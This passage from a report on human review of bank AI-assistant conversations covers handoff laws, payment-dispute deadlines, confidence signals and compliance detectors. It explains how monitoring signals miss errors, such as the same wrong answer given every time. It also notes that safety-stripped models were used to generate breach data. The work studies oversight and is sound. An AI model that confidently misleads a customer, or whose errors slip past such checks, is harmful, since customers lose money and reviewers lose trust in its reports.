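- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day of the request, at which an agent will call or connect.

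Once an agent has joined, the business must make a good-faith effort to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait, including queues, under an hour. The 15-minute duty does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail.

Published accounts of the law differ, and a bank that relied on one could build the wrong process. The signed text sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) mentions only the $5,000. GovBuddy's own summary mentions only the $10,000, and it includes a rulemaking power for the attorney general that legislators had removed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the June version, gives the appointment limit as one hour in its opening summary and as one business day, which is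 correct, further on.

The five-minute limit comes from an early draft. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reports that the limit changed from five minutes to 15, and that the flat requirement then became a good-faith effort. In March, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) still objected to the five-minute limit and to a ten-minute cap on total hold time.

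Under the law's definition, a business acts in "good faith" if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. One customer's 20-minute wait therefore does not prove a violation. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. A bank would want to record when each request arrives and when an agent joins, to see whether its standards work.

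Recognising a request for a person is itself a triage problem. A platform complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". A button marked "speak to a person" is unambiguous, but a typed request such as "can someone actually look at this?" is harder to recognise than "agent". It is unclear from the text whether a bank with a working button is liable when its chatbot misreads a typed request. A missed request is still a false negative, and the bank can find such misses with little effort by searching old conversations for customers who asked twice.

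It is also unclear how far the law applies to banks. It does not exempt them, and the California Bankers Association opposed the bill. But the law covers only services that customers pay for, and it excludes those with a free option and a chance to pay for an upgrade later. A bank that offers a free current account and a paid premium one might argue that the law does not cover the free account. A court could reject that argument, and the bank would gain little from running two handoff processes to preserve it.

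### Whether a deadline helps or hinders triage

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who introduced the bill, argued that automated systems often misunderstand complex or sensitive problems, repeat scripted replies or cut people off. A union, the Communications Workers of America's District 9, sponsored the bill (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, 2026). A coalition of unions added that companies use chatbots to replace qualified staff. Unions have an interest in those jobs, but that does not make the complaint about chatbots wrong.

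The most relevant objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce, in a June letter that associations of bankers, credit unions and insurers joined. CalChamber (2026) argued that rigid time limits could make it harder for firms to sort contacts by urgency, safety and fraud risk, and could push agents to hurry. The letter contains no measurements of either effect, but the first follows when staff are limited. Suppose 300 of the example bank's 10,000 daily conversations include a request for a person, and the bank has only enough staff to handle 300. If every request had to reach an agent within 15 minutes, those requests would take up all the staff, and a question about branch opening hours would take priority over a suspected fraud whose victim had not asked for a person.

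The appointment option in the signed law partly solves this problem. A bank can put off the question about opening hours until tomorrow and keep today's agents for fraud. It can also spread out a sudden rush, which addresses CalChamber's worry about staffing for peak demand at all times. But appointments only delay the work, so a bank that gets more requests every day than it can handle will still need more staff or an assistant that gives customers less reason to ask for a person.

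Legislators accepted some of CalChamber's other requests. The final text defines residence by account address and excuses failures during power shutoffs and telecoms outages. It omits the condition that the chatbot must first fail to solve the problem. The 15 minutes start when the customer asks, so another attempt by the chatbot uses up part of that time.

CalChamber had also asked whether any live agent would do, or only one with the right skills. The signed law defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support, with no mention of skills. A bank could therefore connect a fraud victim to a general agent after 14 minutes, then place them in a queue for the fraud team, and still meet the limits. Compliance with AB 1609 is a poor measure of whether the customer reached someone who could help.

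A request for a person is a weak signal of need because many customers give up first. The Senate committee cites a company's own survey in which 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group said they would wait 11 minutes or more. These answers may not match what people actually do, but they suggest that most customers who want an agent would not wait 15 minutes.

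### When dissatisfaction becomes a complaint

UK financial firms have some duties that apply even when the customer hasn't requested anything. The FCA's handbook defines a complaint as an oral or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, whether justified or not, in which the customer alleges actual or possible financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer does not have to use the word "complaint" or sound angry. "I waited as you told me to, and now my rent is late" counts as a complaint, while "Your app is ugly" probably does not, because it alleges no loss or distress.

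The firm must then investigate competently, diligently and impartially. It generally has eight weeks to send a final response, or 15 business days for most complaints about payment services. The standard concerns the quality of the investigation, so an assistant may record a complaint and gather the facts. A bank would find it harder to show that an investigation was impartial if the assistant whose answer caused the complaint also decided the outcome. That is a good reason to send such complaints to a person, even though the definition does not require it.

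A firm can use a shorter process for a complaint if it resolves the complaint by the end of the third business day after receiving it and the customer accepts its response. The firm must still write to the customer and mention the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms. An assistant that treats "OK, thanks" as acceptance will sometimes close a complaint from a customer who was only being polite.

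### When a customer reports an unauthorised payment

The strictest deadlines apply to payments the customer did not authorise. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 derive from the EU's second Payment Services Directive and set nearly the same duties. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments, while separate rules cover credit cards.

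| | Customer's notice | Bank's duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU | Without undue delay, and within 13 months of the debit | Refund the payment and restore the account | End of the next business day |
| US, Regulation E | Within 60 days of the statement that first shows the error | Investigate, then correct any error within one business day of finding it | 10 business days to investigate, or usually 45 days if the bank credits the money provisionally |

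In the UK and the EU, a bank can hold back the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities in writing. It also has to prevent further use of a card once the customer has reported it stolen or misused. A program could meet all these duties without a person if it recognised the report, blocked the card and paid the refund on time.

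For limiting a customer's liability, Regulation E treats notice as given once the customer has taken the steps reasonably necessary to give the bank the information, whether or not any particular employee receives it. For error claims, the official commentary lets a bank require customers to use a particular phone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for referring customers there if they contact the bank another way. An assistant that receives a report should therefore either record it or tell the customer where to make it.

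### Signs of vulnerability

No equivalent form of words marks a customer as vulnerable. The FCA's 2021 guidance describes four drivers of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy or digital skills. Under the guidance, frontline staff should recognise signs of these and respond to them. A bank that puts an AI assistant on the front line gives part of that task to software, and tests of detectors can measure how well software does it.

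The FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including those in vulnerable circumstances. It does not set a deadline for responding when a customer discloses a vulnerability, or require firms to pass every such customer to a person. A customer who mentions poor eyesight may need only larger text, and sending every disclosure to a person would make some customers repeat painful details to a stranger for no benefit. The bank still needs to record the disclosure and change how it treats the customer. For illness, debt or bereavement, it will often be safest to have a trained person do this.

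### What supervisors expect of the process

Regulators' statements on generative AI mostly cover how firms should run their checks and seldom specify which conversations to check. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, recommends in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider human review of model outputs and keep logs of prompts and outputs. The report creates no new legal duties.

Hong Kong's banking regulator went further in guidance it issued in August 2024. It expects banks to keep a person in control during the early stages of a customer-facing generative AI system. It also expects them to let customers opt out and ask for a person where possible, and to give customers a way to request a review where it isn't. Under the first expectation, an assistant in its first month would get more human checks than the same assistant a year later, whatever the customer had typed.

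US model-risk guidance, which concerns the harm banks can suffer from faulty models, is little help here because the April 2026 version excludes generative AI. Other laws still apply to a bank's chatbot. For example, Regulation E applies to a report of an unauthorised debit card payment, whatever software receives it.

### The £420 conversation under these rules

The customer with the £420 card payment did not ask for a person, so AB 1609 would not help the same customer in California. The EU directive would not help either, although losing the rent money could well count as a major difficulty. If the customer had asked, a Californian bank could have complied with the law by offering an appointment the next business day, but that would have left a thief another day to use the card.

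The message is probably not yet a complaint in the UK, because the customer is reporting a problem and has not criticised the bank. It could become one after the three-day reply, for example if the customer answers that they can't wait that long because the rent is due. A bank that checked only the first message would miss this.

The payment rules matter most. A customer who says "I don't recognise this payment" is reporting possible unauthorised use, so the bank should block the card and find out what happened. The UK refund rule covers payments that have gone through, and this one is still pending. Once it has gone through and the bank knows the customer did not authorise it, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day.

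A bank can use two fixed triggers to avoid missing these duties. The first responds when a customer says they don't recognise a payment, and sends the claim to the fraud team or to a program that can block the card and open a dispute. The second checks the action log and alerts a person if the block or the dispute is still missing an hour after the claim, or if the refund is missing as its deadline approaches. The second trigger works only if the bank recognised the claim, so the random checks of unflagged conversations should include a search for payment disputes that the assistant answered as ordinary questions.

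## Whether a model's own confidence is a usable signal

A fixed rule can flag a conversation for review when the customer reports an unrecognised payment or asks for a person. Most conversations contain no such statement, so the bank needs a score to decide which of the rest to review. The easiest score to obtain is the model's own confidence in its answer, because a program can compute it for every reply before anyone reads one.

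A confidence score can rank answers well, be well calibrated, or both. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If all errors are about equally serious, good ranking is enough to choose a fixed number of answers for review, but using a fixed confidence cut-off also requires good calibration.

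### How each signal is computed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate token a probability before choosing. A program can average the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole reply, or take the lowest probability in the part containing the final answer. *Confidently Wrong* tested both scores on questions about company filings. Both require almost no extra computation, but they measure how predictable the wording is, so a true answer that could be phrased many ways can score low and a false one in familiar wording can score high.

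The bank can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 when it answers, which is the simplest method. A variant called P(True) shows the model the question and its answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the first word of the response. In both cases the model is assessing its own answer, so a gap in its knowledge affects both the answer and the assessment.

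Agreement among repeated answers needs more computation. The program puts the same question to the model perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how many replies match. Matching numbers is easy, but two sentences can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, handles this by first grouping the replies by meaning. If p is the share of replies in each group, the entropy is

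H = −Σ p log₂ p

If seven of ten replies to the £420 message tell the customer to wait, two offer to block the card and one suggests contacting the shop, the entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten say to wait, it is zero. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) says the method gives strong results across tasks, but notes that high entropy shows only that the model is uncertain, not why.

Some assistants look up the bank's policy pages before they answer, so their replies can be checked against the retrieved text. A program splits the reply into separate claims and uses a model to judge whether the text supports each one. This can catch an invented fee or deadline, but it does not check whether the page itself is correct.

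| Signal | Extra computation | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | False statements in familiar wording |
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | Errors the model cannot recognise |
| P(True) | One more pass through the model | Errors the model cannot recognise |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Several more replies | The same wrong answer every time |
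| Support in retrieved documents | One or more further model calls | Outdated pages, and true answers to the wrong question |

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a bank used to make customers wait for a payment to clear before disputing it. The bank dropped that rule in June but left the old page where its assistant can find it. The assistant retrieves the page and wrongly tells a customer to wait. The token probabilities are likely to be high because the reply nearly copies text in the prompt. Stated confidence is also likely to be high because a document supports the answer. Ten repeated replies will probably agree, and the support check passes because the rule is on the page. Combining these signals would not catch the error, because they all depend on the same outdated page.

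That example is based on reasoning, not an experiment, but experiments on errors from a model's own memory show a similar pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong, and compared errors that varied between samples with errors that stayed the same. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. When the AUROC is below 0.5, wrong answers tend to look safer than right ones. P(True) did a little better on the consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

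Larger models do not seem to solve this problem. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that vary when a question is repeated became rarer with size, while errors that stay the same remained about as common or rose slightly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats without variation are wrong.

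The figures for finance are lower but still serious. *Confidently Wrong* reports that when all eight of a model's answers to a filings question agreed, they were wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three models tested, was right on 70% of questions but gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 19%. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 60% and gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 5%, because its answers varied more. A bank that chose Qwen3-8B for its accuracy would get fewer errors overall, but more errors that checking for agreement cannot catch.

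A second model can help catch errors that come from the first model's memory. A larger model from another developer made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. To make use of this difference, Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and adding the classifier improved detection of consistent errors in every test. However, a second model that reads the same outdated page as the first will probably repeat its mistake.

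The bank can store the page and version behind every reply, so that when a policy changes, staff can find the customers who received the old advice. It can also give each page an expiry date and send any reply that relies on an expired page to a person for review, though this works only if someone maintains the dates.

### How far stated confidence matches accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for answers and probabilities on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, and average accuracy was 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they reported 34% confidence on average, while the true probability was under 10%. This pattern is a problem for a bank if its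 harder questions, such as those about pension transfers, are also the ones where a mistake costs most.

The usefulness of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while always reporting 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is not a pure test of calibration, but a bank should not use a model's confidence figure as it stands if the model scores worse than that baseline.

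Stated confidence is even harder to use when the review threshold is high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it stated about 98% confidence. In the tests with buried evidence, it stated confidence of 90% or more for 118 of its 123 answers. Reviewing only the answers below 90% would have caught about four of its 26 errors. For the £420 payment, the break-even rule is to review answers below 98.8% confidence, so the bank would be relying on differences of a fraction of a percentage point between answers that almost all score about 98%. In the same audit, Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy.

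Evidence on whether extended reasoning helps is mixed. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. On prediction-market questions, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration, with an error of 0.395 against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper concludes that extra reasoning hurts, but that comparison uses different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning, whereas the GPT-5 comparison uses the same model at each setting.

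### Tests on financial questions

Few calibration tests of current models on financial questions appear to exist, and the ones described here use analysts' tasks, not customers' messages. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research systems, found only six systems with both good accuracy and good calibration. Several deep-research products had calibration errors above 80%. An average gap that large between confidence and accuracy mainly shows that the products were very sure and usually wrong, although the paper takes it to mean that their confidence has essentially no relation to correctness.

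*Op-Fed* (2025) had models label passages from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. On two labelling tasks, GPT-5's calibration errors were 0.20 and 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.1's were 0.09 and 0.17, so neither model was better calibrated on both. The smaller GPT-5 nano was better calibrated than GPT-5 on both tasks.

*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed financial study. It compares seven confidence measures on five open models that read financial charts and documents. The models' ratings of their own answers were above 80% confidence for 87% to 94% of their errors. P(True) ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.77, but its calibration error was still around 0.3.

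Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gave the better-calibrated confidence measures. But the models answered only 35% to 61% of questions correctly, depending on the test, and no confidence measure could make up for that low accuracy. With a single threshold for all five models, almost no answers could go out unreviewed at an error rate of 5% or less. The best single model could release about half of its answers to one set of chart questions. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same test questions, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably release fewer.

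One of the probes comes close to a support check. It compares the model's internal activity when given the real chart with its activity when given a blank one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues picked out questions where the first token of the answer stayed the same after they replaced the chart with a random image, which suggests that the model wasn't using the chart. On the largest test, 42% of those answers were right. The models' average self-rating was 91%, while the probe's average confidence was 49%. A bank could try the same with text by removing the policy page and checking whether the reply changes. That might catch a reply that wasn't based on the page, but not one that repeats an outdated page.

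Probes are also better at detecting unanimous errors. Among unanimous answers to filings questions, the probe in *Confidently Wrong* had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single measure from the model's output. Using the probe to select 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers for review caught 45% of all errors, compared with 37% using P(True). But a firm can use a probe only if it runs the model itself, because commercial services do not normally expose the model's internal activity. The probe's AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when the researchers moved it from one set of financial questions to another, so a bank would need to retrain it for each type of question.

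### Letting the model decide when to escalate

A bank could tell the model to hand over to a person whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose proof gave the threshold for a perfect reviewer, also tested how eight models choose when to hand over. The models predicted decisions that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled, or whether readers labelled a comment toxic. For each prediction, the model then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

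Most prompts included a statistic about similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got a loan. The researchers varied the accuracy that this statistic implied to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. A bank that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see its handoffs drop sharply even if it kept the same instructions.

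The researchers then removed the statistic and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The inferred estimate was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). This is less direct evidence of overconfidence than stated estimates would be, because a model might escalate a loan decision for reasons other than doubt. Estimates that were close on average could also be far off in particular cases. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but the inferred figure was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

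Next, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. This table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

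Stating costs alone had little or no effect on Qwen but improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that it has no effect. Both models did best with costs and reasoning together, but even then GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) looked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film-preference questions that were not in its training data.

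However, the prompt had supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it was between 48% and 68%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. It had learned to apply a cost rule but not to judge its own answers. A bank could supply real figures from its random checks, such as the share of card-payment answers that were right last month. Every answer on that subject would then have the same figure, so it could help the bank choose which subjects to review but not identify the bad answers within a subject.

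### Combining confidence signals in content moderation

In the moderation system that Bachar and colleagues built, a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule and returns a single digit for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the rule is unclear". A simple statistical model then estimates the chance that the verdict is right. It uses the probability of each digit, the gap between the top two probabilities, the confidence that the language model states, and whether the language model chose one of the two inconclusive options. The system sends the verdict to a person if the estimate falls below the cost-based threshold.

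The paper counts a correct verdict as the "positive" case, so its "false positive" is a missed error, which is a false negative here. Its headline score of 94% for GPT-4o mini describes how well the system recognises correct verdicts. For a test of about 900 text verdicts, 150 of them wrong, the published scores convert to approximately these counts:

| | Best single signal | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|
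| Verdicts sent to a person | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 117 | 105 |
| False positives | 214 | 43 |
| False negatives | 33 | 45 |

Combining the signals removed four-fifths of the false alarms but left 12 more errors undetected. Precision rose from 35% to 71%, while recall fell from 78% to 70%.

The paper reports a cost of $127 without review and $38 with the combined signals, but this overstates the saving. Its formula credits the system twice for each error caught, by leaving the error out of the total and then subtracting its cost. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the ratio in the paper, and each error is counted once, the 150 errors cost 150 without review. Using the combined signals costs about 140, a saving of 7%, and using the best single signal costs about 245, which is more than reviewing nothing.

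A bank's costs are different. With £4 reviews, £200 errors and perfect reviewers, the combined signals in the table would cost about £9,600 and the single signal about £7,900, because a missed error costs far more than an unnecessary review. A bank would therefore have to lower the combined model's threshold, which would probably make it cheaper again because it ranks verdicts better (an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.84). Errors are also rarer at the example bank than in this test. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a 2% error rate would cut precision from 71% to about 20%.

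The method should carry over better than the numbers. The inconclusive options look especially useful, because a bank's assistant could report that an account record is missing or that no policy covers the case. The token probabilities are harder to reuse, because in moderation they apply to one digit that contains the whole decision, while a customer gets several sentences. Even in moderation, the combined signals did worse than the best single signal for two of nine models on short videos, on a measure that gives errors and correct verdicts equal weight. A bank would need its own labelled conversations to find out whether the method works there.

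### What confidence can flag in the £420 conversation

The three-day reply is probably true of pending payments in general, so better calibration would not flag it. Asking the model again should produce the same answer, and a current policy page would support it. But the bank needs to know whether the reply is right for a customer who says they did not make the payment.

The bank could ask the model directly whether the reply deals with everything the customer reported. That might work, but the calibration results above come from questions with known answers, so they do not show how reliable such a judgement would be.

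Confidence may be more useful one step earlier, when a program sorts the customer's message. Like the moderation system, the program could answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether the customer is disputing a payment and whether they are short of money. These questions should be separate because a customer may be doing both, as in the £420 message. If the model puts the probability of a dispute at even 10%, the bank has good reason to send the conversation to a person.

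A model's confidence helps identify answers for review only when the model is uncertain about what the customer means. If it interprets "I don't recognise this payment" as a routine question about pending payments every time, its confidence won't reveal the mistake, and the bank will have to identify the message by its wording.

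## Detecting investment advice, rule breaches and vulnerable customers

The simplest way to identify a message by its wording is to search it for words or phrases on a list. A bank might flag every conversation that contains "fraud", "scam" or "guaranteed return". The search takes very little computing, and staff can see exactly why it flagged a conversation. It can work for statements that customers phrase in only a few ways. It works badly for breaches of financial rules, because lawful and unlawful conversations often use the same words.

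### Why keyword lists fail

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a compliance detector they built at Alibaba Cloud. Their data pairs "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements". A keyword list that covers "fabricate" and its variants flags both, although an auditor might ask the second.

Other breaches involve no suspicious words. One test query asks about changing a merchant's category code and whitelisting certain partners so that the bank's risk checks treat them less strictly. The writer presents this as a fix for false alarms and denies trying to bypass compliance. The benchmark still labels the query as an internal control failure, because the change would quietly weaken an approved control.

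More refined methods that still rely only on words have the same weakness. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs to tell whether a sales reply exploited a customer's difficulties. They were right about 63% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%. A small language model that read both the customer's message and the reply was right 83% of the time. Word frequencies worked much better for picking exploitative sales replies out of all replies (an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86), probably because sales pitches have a recognisable vocabulary.

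Fixed rules also work poorly when the meaning of a conversation shifts over several turns, as Jiang and Wu (2026) argue in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*. Their detector, FinSec, combines checks for suspicious behaviour, delayed risks and unsafe meaning. They report an F1 score of 90%, which is 6 to 14 percentage points above the systems they compared it with. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so at 90% neither can be below about 82%. A bank can't work out from F1 alone how many false alarms to expect, because that also depends on how common risky conversations are.

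### Where information becomes a recommendation

In the United States, explaining how investments work is education, while advising a person to buy, sell or hold a particular security can be regulated advice. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from the asset manager BlackRock, describes regulated advice as typically a personalised call to action based on the recipient's finances, goals and risk tolerance. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees investment advice, and FINRA has its own rules on recommendations. EU and UK rules make a similar distinction based on whether a firm gives a "personal recommendation", meaning one it presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances.

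Suppose a customer tells an assistant that they plan to retire in two years and asks about bond funds. "Bond funds usually fall when interest rates rise" is information. "As you retire in two years and can't afford a loss, move your savings into our short-term fund" is a recommendation. "People close to retirement often prefer short-term funds" is harder to classify. It would be harmless in a leaflet, but this customer will probably hear it as advice because they have just mentioned their retirement.

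A detector needs the earlier messages as well as the latest reply, and a definition of advice that matches the law where the customer lives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a communication as advice is subjective and requires context, legal precedent and expertise.

### Advice that builds up over several turns

Real conversations with expert labels are scarce, so Li and colleagues generated their own. They chose settings for each dialogue, such as the customer's financial knowledge, the type of investment and how cautious the assistant should be. A language model turned these settings into a short scenario, and GPT-4o wrote the conversation. For about one-sixth of the data, they used several models together to plan a conversation, play a customer seeking advice and judge whether the attempt had succeeded.

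The dialogues follow two patterns. In a sequential dialogue, the customer's questions become more direct until the last one prompts a recommendation. In a contextual dialogue, each question and answer looks harmless on its own, but the answers together amount to advice. The researchers generated 300 dialogues for each combination of pattern and label, half with five turns and half with ten, and kept 80% for testing.

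A language model then classified each complete conversation by whether it contained investment advice or a request for it. The researchers gave the model either instructions alone or instructions plus six labelled examples, chosen at random or for their similarity to the conversation. The table shows recall.

| | Sequential, 5 turns | Sequential, 10 turns | Contextual, 5 turns | Contextual, 10 turns |
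|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Six random examples | 95% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| Six similar examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

Similar examples raised recall from 54% to 83% on short contextual dialogues and from 42% to 84% on long ones. They helped less on long sequential dialogues, where random examples worked better. Each figure is based on at most about 120 dialogues, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

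One of the published contextual dialogues has five questions about bonds. The customer first asks what to consider before investing in high-yield bonds, and the assistant lists factors such as credit risk and the issuer's financial health. Asked about volatile markets, the assistant says these bonds are more sensitive to downturns. It then suggests managing risk through diversification, higher credit ratings, shorter maturities and active management. The last two answers explain yield and ways to diversify. According to Li and colleagues, a customer could combine these answers into a personal investment strategy.

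It is debatable whether that is investment advice. The customer never mentions their age, savings or plans, and the assistant never names a security. Under the judge's instructions, general financial concepts and educational content also do not count as advice. A compliance lawyer might well approve this conversation, so some of the judge's apparent misses could be correct decisions.

The published sequential dialogue is a clearer case for review. The customer starts by looking for a safe way to invest in bonds and ends by asking how someone with a low tolerance for risk can maximise returns on high-yield bonds. The assistant replies that the company's own high-yield products are structured to achieve this, which links a risky product to the customer's stated wish for safety.

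Language models also produced the reference labels. If those labels are systematically wrong about where the legal boundary lies, the judge will learn the same error from the six examples, and its measured recall will rise even though it applies the law no more accurately. A bank could check this with little effort by asking its compliance staff to label a hundred of the dialogues without seeing the existing labels.

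The paper also gives no precision or false-positive rate, which is a bigger gap. Li and colleagues chose recall because they consider a missed piece of advice worse than a false alarm, though they say a deployed system would also have to take false alarms into account. But a judge that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall. Recall alone therefore doesn't show whether the examples taught the model to recognise contextual advice or made it more likely to flag anything about investments.

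Even a false-positive rate measured on this dataset would probably be too low. The model wrote the advice-free dialogues under instructions to leave out anything doubtful and to avoid the customer's own strategy or preferences. Real customers often talk about themselves while asking questions that an assistant can safely answer. A bank should measure false alarms on those conversations, because they are the most likely to fill its review queue.

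Li and colleagues propose sending experts the 10% of cases where the judge is most uncertain. This would miss errors that the judge makes confidently, and the researchers also found that models were often highly confident about contextual dialogues even when they were wrong.

### Checking conversations against financial regulations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2024), Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan examined how GPT-2 Small, a very limited model by current standards, processed prompts about possible violations of US fair-lending law. Dou and colleagues have since trained a detector for breaches of financial rules on examples derived from a much larger body of regulation.

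A language model extracted prohibited behaviours from 3,120 public documents issued by Chinese financial regulators, software grouped similar ones, and three senior financial experts corrected the groups. The resulting taxonomy has 11 categories and 35 subcategories. Some concern customers directly, such as misleading marketing, forced bundling of products, improper debt collection and obstruction of complaints. Many others, such as embezzlement and late reports to regulators, are more relevant to an assistant that helps bank staff.

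The team generated queries that sought help with each kind of breach, then disguised many of them with jargon, distracting detail or a plausible business reason. It paired each query with a lawful one on the same subject. Language models, including some whose safety training had been removed, answered the queries, and other models labelled the answers by majority vote. The detector, FinGuard, is a relatively small model trained on a sample of this data. In further training, it wrote new queries and tried to classify them, earning the highest reward for writing queries that it classified correctly about half the time.

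For the test set, three financial experts checked the existing labels on 1,050 query-response pairs. They initially agreed on 86.9%, and after discussion they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs they still disagreed on. The resulting labels are better evidence than labels from language models alone. However, the experts could see the existing labels, which may have influenced them, and the discarded pairs were probably among the hardest.

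The paper reports F1 scores but not recall or false-positive rates. The table below adds the F1 score a program would get by flagging everything, calculated from the share of breaches in the test set.

| F1 score | Customer's query | Assistant's response |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.5% | 73.5% |
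| FinGuard | 90.2% | 85.4% |

The query scores are less impressive than they look because 73% of the queries are requests for a rule breach. A program that flagged every query would beat both large general-purpose models and trail FinGuard by only six points. The response scores are more informative, since only 31% of responses break a rule, and more relevant to a bank deciding which of its assistant's answers to review.

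An F1 of 85.4% for responses means that recall is at least 75% and that the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 15%. If precision and recall were equal, FinGuard would have missed 46 of the 315 non-compliant responses and wrongly flagged 46 of the 705 compliant ones, a false-positive rate of 6.5%. Breaches are much rarer in ordinary customer service, so false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real breaches.

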